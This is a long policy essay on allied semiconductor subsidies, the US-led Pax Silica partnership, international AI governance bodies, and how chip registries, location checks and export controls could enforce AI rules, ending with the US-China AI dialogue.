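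WTO cases also take too long. The United States complained about European aid to Airbus in 2004 and won permission to retaliate in 2019. The EU, which had complained about aid to Boeing, won permission a year later, and the two sides agreed to a truce in 2021. The WTO's appeal court has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The United States also maintains that no court may question measures it takes for national security, and it defends the CHIPS Act as one.

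The simplest reason allies have not sued one another is that nearly all of them subsidise chips. A Korean complaint about American grants would invite an American complaint about Korean tax breaks.

### Where governments have held back

Some governments accept limits on subsidies. Germany, for example, needed the European Commission's approval for its aid to Intel. CSIS contrasts this with the United States, where the federal government has no power to regulate the subsidies states offer. New York alone promised Micron $5.5 billion.

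The EU can control subsidies because its member governments gave the Commission the power, by treaty, to block them. Even so, the Commission has loosened its rules for chips, and in 2023 it let governments match foreign subsidies for clean technology. The matching rule limits bidding between member states but draws them into a subsidy race with the rest of the world. No allied institution has similar authority over the United States, South Korea or Japan, and Congress seems unlikely to create one.

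Voluntary truces have held in narrower cases. Since 1978 a group of rich exporting countries has limited the cheap loans they offer to foreign buyers of their goods by setting minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods. The agreement is not binding, but each government can see the terms of the others' loans. In 2019 Kansas and Missouri agreed to stop paying companies to move existing jobs across the state line in Kansas City. They can still compete for new jobs, and the truce did not stop Kansas from passing a law in 2024 to help pay for stadiums that would lure Missouri's professional sports teams.

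Both truces cover something outsiders can observe and compare, a loan's interest rate or a company's move across town. Support for a fab comes as grants, tax credits, cheap land, electricity, water and state loans, so if a treaty limited only one of these, governments could switch to another. Chip subsidies would therefore be harder to limit than export loans. A ban on paying companies to move an existing or announced fab from one ally to another might be workable, and it would stop the most wasteful bidding while still allowing the subsidies that bring production out of Taiwan.

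### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's answer is Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains led by Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top official for economic affairs. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in Washington in December 2025. According to Asia Times, it formalises an alliance on chips and AI that three successive administrations had been building.

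In the declaration that accompanies Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories describe a "shared vision" of closer economic partnership. They encourage joint work on everything from minerals and energy to chips and AI models, want to reduce "excessive dependencies", and intend to protect sensitive technology and build trusted data networks. They mention subsidies only indirectly, in a reference to "shared efforts on investment security practices, infrastructure, and incentives". The text is about a page and a half long and contains no sums of money, deadlines, enforcement or dispute settlement procedure.

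A tougher version is also in circulation. The text printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* refers to "coercive" dependencies, "state-backed" overcapacity and "countries or entities of concern", all plainly allusions to China, and credits Trump with calling for a new era of economic diplomacy. Japan's version omits all of this. It also omits a phrase that matters for subsidies. In the tougher text, members will act against the non-market practices "of third countries", meaning outsiders. Without those words, the Japanese passage on overcapacity could in principle cover a member's own subsidies.

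Pax Silica grew quickly. India, which had not attended the launch, signed in February 2026 on the last day of the AI summit it hosted, according to Bhandari (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment. Ten more countries, including Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, joined around the time of a second summit in Washington in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, when 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI policy.

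The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU in the same week as the June summit, three weeks after proposing Chips Act 2.0. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission presents international cooperation as part of technological sovereignty. France disagreed, and French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report relayed by Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in China's Global Times. The Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement without legal force. This made it easier to sign, but it is also the best reason to doubt that the declaration will change anything.

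Taiwan attended Pax Silica's December meeting as a guest but has not signed. The Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips presumes the reason is China's claim to the island, which also caused difficulty for Chip 4. The United States deals with Taiwan through a bilateral trade agreement instead. A promise by Pax Silica's members to share chips or limit subsidies would therefore not bind Taiwan, which has the most chips to share.

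### What has it paid for?

In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. The $250 million equals 0.8% of the CHIPS Act's manufacturing grants. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, it was unclear from public records how much of the money Congress had provided or the department had spent.

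The most concrete project is the "Silicon Highway", a cargo-verification system that would start in Panama. It would combine shipping and customs records, use AI to flag suspicious shipments and let trusted companies through faster. The State Department invited bids on 12 August and closed the competition eight days later. It offered up to $50 million, although the official listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won. The system could help catch smuggled accelerators, which matters more since November's reports of Nvidia chips reaching China. It would not make any chips, and there is no public record of Pax Silica money reaching a fab.

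On 15 November, Helberg gathered members in San Francisco to sign a second declaration. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration sets up five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security, and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Only ten governments signed: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

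No EU country is on that list. Three days earlier, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026) had reported that EU governments objected to vague definitions and feared losing the freedom to make their own rules. In June, Germany and the Netherlands had been willing to join a supply-chain partnership, but not the wider economic security pact that Washington wanted by November. The working groups can discuss industrial hubs, but without Taiwan or the Netherlands, where ASML builds its machines.

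### Does it restrain anyone?

Pax Silica has not visibly restrained its members' tariffs or subsidies. Trump signed the first chip tariff a month after the partnership's launch, and the tariff's exemptions depend on how a buyer uses the chips, not on whether the buyer's government is a member. Taiwan, a non-member, has a detailed quota for duty-free chips, while South Korea, a founding member, has a promise of terms "no less favourable".

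The declaration's passage on overcapacity also does not protect South Korea from the extra duties that Washington is threatening over South Korean manufacturing capacity. Meanwhile, Japan has put more money into Rapidus, the EU has proposed to pay for a leading-edge foundry, and Seoul is backing four new fabs at home.

The partnership did not settle the dispute over ASML either. According to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*, the Dutch government still opposes unilateral American export controls and uses its membership to show that it takes collective security seriously. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues in *Pax Silica* that Europe's lack of a joint chip policy weakens its bargaining position in a forum where the other side writes the drafts.

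Defenders would answer that Pax Silica is not meant to limit what members spend. The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies* quotes the State Department calling it a "positive-sum partnership" for coordinating with countries that want to remain competitive. In *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026), the Dutch government says it expects the alliance to strengthen the whole chain from raw materials to finished products and to bring in financing and high-tech jobs. On this view, members can subsidise different stages and need not outbid each other, because Australia is strong in minerals, Japan in chemicals, Korea in memory and the Netherlands in machines.

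This answer has some merit, and it fits Gros's point that no region can do everything. Refining minerals outside China is closer to the spare fab in the example than to the contested one, because companies will not do much of it without aid and every member would benefit. The working group on supply chains could divide up such projects, if members funded them. But the argument does not apply to advanced fabs, memory and packaging, where the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU are all subsidising the same stages.

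For those, the most valuable thing members could offer each other is a promise to keep supplying allies during a shortage. The promise would cost nothing in a normal year, and it would make a subsidised fab in Arizona or Dresden partial insurance for the other members. In both versions of the founding declaration, the signatories undertake only to "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners, which would not stop any of them from serving its own customers first.

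## Does national chip policy help or hinder international rules on AI?

Pax Silica's members all want a secure supply of AI hardware, but they disagree about whether governments should regulate AI together. In June 2026 a senior American diplomat told the partnership's summit in Washington that global governance of AI was a myth. Three months later the leaders of at least six other members, including Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models.

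National chip policy could help or hinder international rules on AI. A government that subsidises fabs to beat a rival may refuse any rule that could slow it down. But the countries that make AI chips could enforce such rules by refusing to supply anyone who broke them. That power might shrink as more countries learn to make the chips.

### Which bodies could write the rules?

No international body can order a company to change or withdraw an AI model. Existing bodies study AI, discuss it or agree on principles.

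| Body | What it does | US position |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts report each year on AI's abilities and risks | Voted against appointing the members |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings all governments together, first in Geneva in 2026 and then in New York in 2027 | Rejects UN governance of AI |
| AI summits (Britain 2023, South Korea 2024, France 2025, India 2026) | Issue nonbinding declarations | Refused to sign in France, signed in India |
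| Council of Europe convention on AI | Sets human rights duties for countries that ratify it | Signed under Biden, not ratified |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testers compare their methods | Member |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Promotes cooperation on AI, with China's backing | Opposes it |

The UN General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty in the table that sets rules for AI itself. The treaty could not by itself make an AI company test a model, and countries that ratify it may choose how to apply it to private companies and may leave out national security.

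The safety institutes do the most practical work on advanced models, but governments have been dropping "safety" from their names. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and later that year the members of the institutes' international network renamed it after measurement and evaluation. China's organisation is the newest. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

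On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing. They want outside experts to have enough access to an AI model to judge its risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI reaches agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories include the Netherlands, which supplies the most advanced lithography machines, and Germany, which supplies their mirrors and lasers, but not the United States or China, which have the leading AI companies.

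### Does a race for dominance weaken common rules?

A government that sees AI as a race has a reason to avoid common rules, because they slow its own companies at once and it cannot be sure that its rival will comply. In July 2025 the Trump administration combined its chip policy and AI diplomacy in a single plan, *Winning the Race*. In it, the administration promises to remove unrelated conditions from CHIPS Act projects, export American AI systems and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. China published its own plan the same month. Just Security describes the Chinese plan's emphasis on global cooperation as a direct response to American export controls and talk of dominance, but also finds the two countries converging on some core areas of AI policy.

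In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which 61 others had signed, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain gave a different reason, that the text was too vague on global governance and national security, so a country that declines to sign may still be willing to regulate AI.

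Most of the other countries in the chip supply chain signed. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Singapore, as well as China. A year later, the United States joined the New Delhi summit's declaration. The New Delhi text was easy to accept. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) highlights the line that humanity should share AI's benefits.

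#### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, the United States promoted its own text on AI, having previously refused those of other governments. Thirty-five governments signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which is separate from the Pax Silica declaration. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the partnership, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the same event, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed AI governance through the UN or the Chinese-backed organisation. Helberg also presented the initiative as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation (Brussels Report, 2026).

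The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is milder than MLex's summary of it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment", but they do not mention strict regulation, safety testing or the UN. They also refer to "secure and trusted" AI, a phrase a government could cite in defence of almost any safety law. The text would not oblige a signatory to repeal a law or vote against one.

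It is unclear whether the EU signed the Opportunity Statement. The European Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed the Pax Silica declaration and did not mention a second text. Ecoportal's *EE. UU. publica los primeros resultados de la cumbre Pax Silica 2026* (2026) lists the EU among ten new signatories of the Opportunity Statement, but appears to confuse them with the ten governments that joined Pax Silica that week. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that all members signed, but gives Pax Silica 35 members, which is the number of signatures on the Opportunity Statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) gives the count as 35 "countries and regions", which could include the EU.

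The EU joined Pax Silica without having to give up its AI Act, the 2024 law that bans some uses of AI, regulates risky ones and makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks. When the EU was left out of the launch in December 2025, Helberg spoke of "real material policy and philosophical differences" over AI, Science|Business reported. Six months later he accepted the EU as a member with the act still in force.

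#### Trade pressure on European law

American officials have pressed harder in trade talks than at summits. On 25 August 2025, days after the EU and the United States published their trade statement, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that lower steel tariffs depended on changes to their digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP and Spotify, that could face retaliation. Helberg has since said that the United States would "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad.

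This kind of pressure can work. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. South Korea promised in its trade agreement that its rules for online platforms would not discriminate against American companies.

There is less evidence that US chip policy has changed AI law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. American companies welcomed this, but European companies had also asked for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of Airbus, Mistral and ASML were among those calling for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed were also late. The Commission did not propose postponing the rules for the most capable models, which apply mainly to American developers. South Korea, which has more to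 lose from chip tariffs than almost any other ally, put its own AI law into effect in January 2026, though with a grace period before fines.

The chip threat still matters because Europe's data centres depend on American accelerators. According to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*, EU governments approved membership of the alliance only after American reassurances, and eastern members had asked for guarantees on the flow of AI chips. A government that worries about its chip supply may write weaker rules even if no one in Washington asks it to. This would leave little public record, so it remains a suspicion, though a reasonable one.

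#### Would the United States cooperate without the race?

Biden's record is the best evidence against the argument that chip policy hinders international rules on AI. His administration subsidized fabs, restricted chip exports to China and asked allies to do the same. It also signed the declaration of the first AI summit in 2023 alongside China and sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed by consensus in March 2024. It then signed the Council of Europe convention and founded the network of safety institutes. Chip subsidies and export controls continued after January 2025, while the attitude to common rules changed with the president. This suggests that a dislike of regulation and of the UN explains more of the American refusals to join common rules than industrial policy does.

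Biden's record is a fairly easy test, however, because none of those agreements required an American AI company to do anything burdensome. His chip quotas also divided the EU into two classes of customer, which was poor preparation for joint rule-making.

Allies have also kept joining bodies on both sides. *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (Zhang 2026), a commentary in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that a September 2026 study by CSIS, the Washington think tank, found many middle-sized countries taking part in competing bodies without choosing between them. Zhang uses the finding to argue that American blocs will fail, but the finding equally suggests that joining Pax Silica has not led its members to leave other forums.

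The US government also repeatedly faces the problems that other governments want to regulate. At a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina in September 2026, it urged other countries to avoid Europe's approach. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Axios (2026) that the EU and the US often end up with similar safeguards, though the American ones come from state laws and court cases. California, for example, has required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. Agreement is easier still on narrow subjects. At their June summit, the G7 leaders stressed that companies should build safety settings for children into chatbots, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*.

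### Can the countries that make the chips enforce the rules?

The more hopeful argument is that a small group of chip-producing countries could provide the enforcement that international AI rules lack. This is a form of compute governance, the use of control over AI chips and data centres to monitor or limit AI development.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to regulate than the data and algorithms that AI also needs. Chips are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy. A data centre full of chips is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can count the chips and calculate how much computing they can do. Suppliers can refuse to deliver them, and production depends on a few companies, chiefly TSMC, ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth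 memory.

The quantity of computing is also a rough guide to which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ a second and might average 40% of that in practice, so a cluster of 10,000 would take about a month:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

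A regulator that knew who owned clusters of that size would know who could train such a model, and could ask them what they were doing.

#### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would work like a vehicle registry. The manufacturer would record each accelerator's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner would report when they sell, move or scrap it. Fist and Grunewald (2023) proposed one, along with random inspections, in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a report for the think tank CNAS.

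Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a data centre has registered 100,000 accelerators and secretly sold 1% of them. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of still being there, so the chance that 300 of them all are is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Checking 300 chips, an afternoon's work, would therefore reveal the fraud about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% of the chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance of detecting it.

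A location check does part of this work remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. A chip registered in Singapore but running in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A smuggler cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light allows, and delaying it would only make the chip seem farther away.

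Location checks show where a chip is, but not who is using it. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and the chips would pass every check. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could answer the checks from anywhere. A chip disconnected from the internet cannot answer, although the lack of a response would give inspectors a reason to investigate.

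Congress has bills for both problems. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced in May 2025, would require exported accelerators to have location verification within 180 days of the law's passage. Exporters would have to report any chip that turned up in the wrong place, and the Commerce Department could keep what amounts to a registry of exports, recording each chip's location and user. Trump's 2025 AI plan also recommends exploring location checks. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to renting chips over the internet.

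Nvidia opposes compulsory tracking and said in August 2025 that its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have any. That December it announced optional software that lets customers monitor their own chips, including their location. A government could require a similar system fairly cheaply, since much of the technology exists.

#### What a buyer has already accepted

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example of a country accepting supervision in return for chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest accelerators for the Abu Dhabi company G42, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. In February 2026, according to Middle East AI News, G42 proposed a system that would use cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits to continuously show the location, control and authorised use of American chips in its data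 centres. G42 offers the system as a model for other Pax Silica countries. At the June summit, the Emirati government proposed a similar platform for all of Pax Silica.

In November, ten Pax Silica members, including the United Arab Emirates, agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). It is unclear how they will monitor the commitment, as Bureaucracy Times points out.

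All these measures are meant to keep chips away from China, and none requires a buyer to test its models, report an accident or limit what it trains. Extending checks on a chip's location to cover whether its owner follows a safety rule would be a small technical change but a large political one, and no government has done it.

#### Who would enforce the rules on the United States?

Nuclear technology offers a precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 the group's members have generally sold reactors and fuel only to countries that open all their nuclear sites to international inspectors. The condition works because few countries can supply a reactor, and most buyers prefer inspections to going without one. But it applies only to buyers that have no nuclear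 weapons. The United States and the other established nuclear powers, which made the rules, never accepted them for their own weapons programmes. In 2008 Washington persuaded the group to exempt India.

Export controls on chips can't enforce AI rules on American companies, which train most of the leading models. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Refusing to export chips can therefore put pressure on the owners of the remaining 18% or so, and on China to the extent that it still buys foreign chips. Allies could withhold TSMC's processors or ASML's machines from the United States, but they are unwilling to because they depend on it for defence, so only an American law could bind American companies.

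The United States has also used its control of chips for other purposes, which makes it less credible as a defender of common rules. It approved large sales of advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, and Trump has threatened to withhold chips from allies because of their digital laws. Bhandari, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that some observers see Pax Silica as a group whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, but he thinks the initiative was always more about promoting American AI. If he is right, its members would act more as customers for American AI than as joint regulators.

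Fear of these controls can also undermine them. In July 2025, after members of Congress had proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or remote shut-off features. Beijing had other reasons to favour Chinese chips, but the proposal gave it a good excuse to do so. A registry run by an international body and covering American data centres too would be harder to portray as espionage, but the United States has not yet agreed to one.

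The computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halve it about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips for a month would need 1,250 two years later, few enough to fit in an ordinary data centre. Regulators could still monitor the largest clusters, where the newest abilities usually appear first. Chip controls can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, which gives time to prepare for it, but they cannot prevent that spread permanently.

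### Does technological sovereignty weaken this control?

Compute governance relies on having few chip suppliers, and governments are spending heavily to create more. If TSMC were the only source of advanced processors, one government could cut off a company that broke an agreed rule. If Japan, the EU, South Korea, the United States and Taiwan all had leading-edge foundries, a company refused by one country might try another.

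Helberg argues on economic grounds that countries that try to rebuild the whole supply chain at home will end up in "synchronized mediocrity", Startmag reports. He proposes "innovation sovereignty" instead, in which trusted partners specialise. The United States weakens its case for this approach by subsidising chip fabrication, memory and packaging at home.

The new foundries would make monitoring only slightly harder, because five companies can send their sales records to a registry almost as easily as one. All the planned allied fabs would be in countries that already cooperate on export controls, and all would need ASML's machines for their finest layers. The control point would move from fabrication to lithography, which still has a single supplier. The allies could lose this advantage if they offered looser conditions to win customers, but they could prevent that by agreeing on conditions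 beforehand.

Any effect is also probably years away, because the Japanese foundry Rapidus has not yet started volume production and the EU's foundry is only a proposal. Governments therefore have several years to use the concentration of supply to support common rules, but so far they have shown little interest in doing so.

Chinese production is a much greater threat to this kind of control, because a Chinese foundry would not report to a registry run by Washington and its allies. Huawei still makes a small share of the world's AI chips, but export controls give China a strong reason to increase that share. Zhang cites an Associated Press report from June 2026 that found the controls were helping Chinese chipmakers grow and eroding Nvidia's lead in China. A state newspaper has an interest in that conclusion, but the Chinese government's reluctance to let in Nvidia's H200 chips also supports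 it. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably still have tried to replace Nvidia, though more slowly and with better foreign machines. It is hard to say whether the controls have, on balance, shortened or prolonged China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

Chip sovereignty may also help international rules by protecting the governments that want them. The EU is the most active supporter of AI regulation, and Trump has threatened to restrict chip exports over its digital laws. If Europe had its own source of accelerators, even inferior ones, it could keep its AI Act with less fear of losing the chips for its data centres. It could also more easily defy international rules it disliked. But in 2026 the US controls the most chip exports and is the government most likely to resist common rules. Spreading some production among allies would therefore probably improve the chance of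 agreement, though this is uncertain because the fabs have not been built yet.

### What does the US-China dialogue leave to allies?

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, are talking about AI despite their rivalry. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 helped to make the two countries' approach to AI issues more pragmatic. After another summit in September, the US government announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

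The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks includes that promise.

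The two governments began the dialogue while competing hard over chips, which is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument. Its documented results are a communication channel and some general statements. The channel could still be valuable if an AI system caused serious damage across borders, because each government could quickly find out whether the other had done it on purpose. Third countries would benefit too.

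Cold War arms control also began with bilateral talks. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and jointly drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which other countries could sign from 1968. Bilateral talks on AI might likewise produce a draft that the UN dialogue or a later summit could adopt. Allies would then get a treaty sooner than through a negotiation among 190 governments, but they would have little say over its contents.

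Allies have more immediate reasons to worry, because they have no seat in the dialogue and Washington has settled chip questions with Beijing without them before, as it did with H200 sales and the ownership rule behind the Nexperia dispute. If Trump offered looser chip controls in exchange for Chinese guardrails, ASML and SK hynix might regain some of their Chinese business, but only after losing sales for years under a policy that their governments had no part in ending. Since the guardrails are still undefined, allies cannot tell whether chips are part of the bargain.

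Some allies are organising on their own, for example through the September call for mandatory testing. G7 leaders have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign the September call, but Stanciuc reports that he wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20.

The United States and China could agree on their own to limit how much computing power a company may use to train a model, but they would struggle to verify each other's compliance without Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. This is the allies' strongest claim to a seat in negotiations. Counting the chips in American data centres would require production records from TSMC, which makes most of them, and memory sales records from SK hynix and Samsung. Counting China's would be harder, but ASML knows which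 lithography machines it has sold there and how heavily customers use the ones it services.
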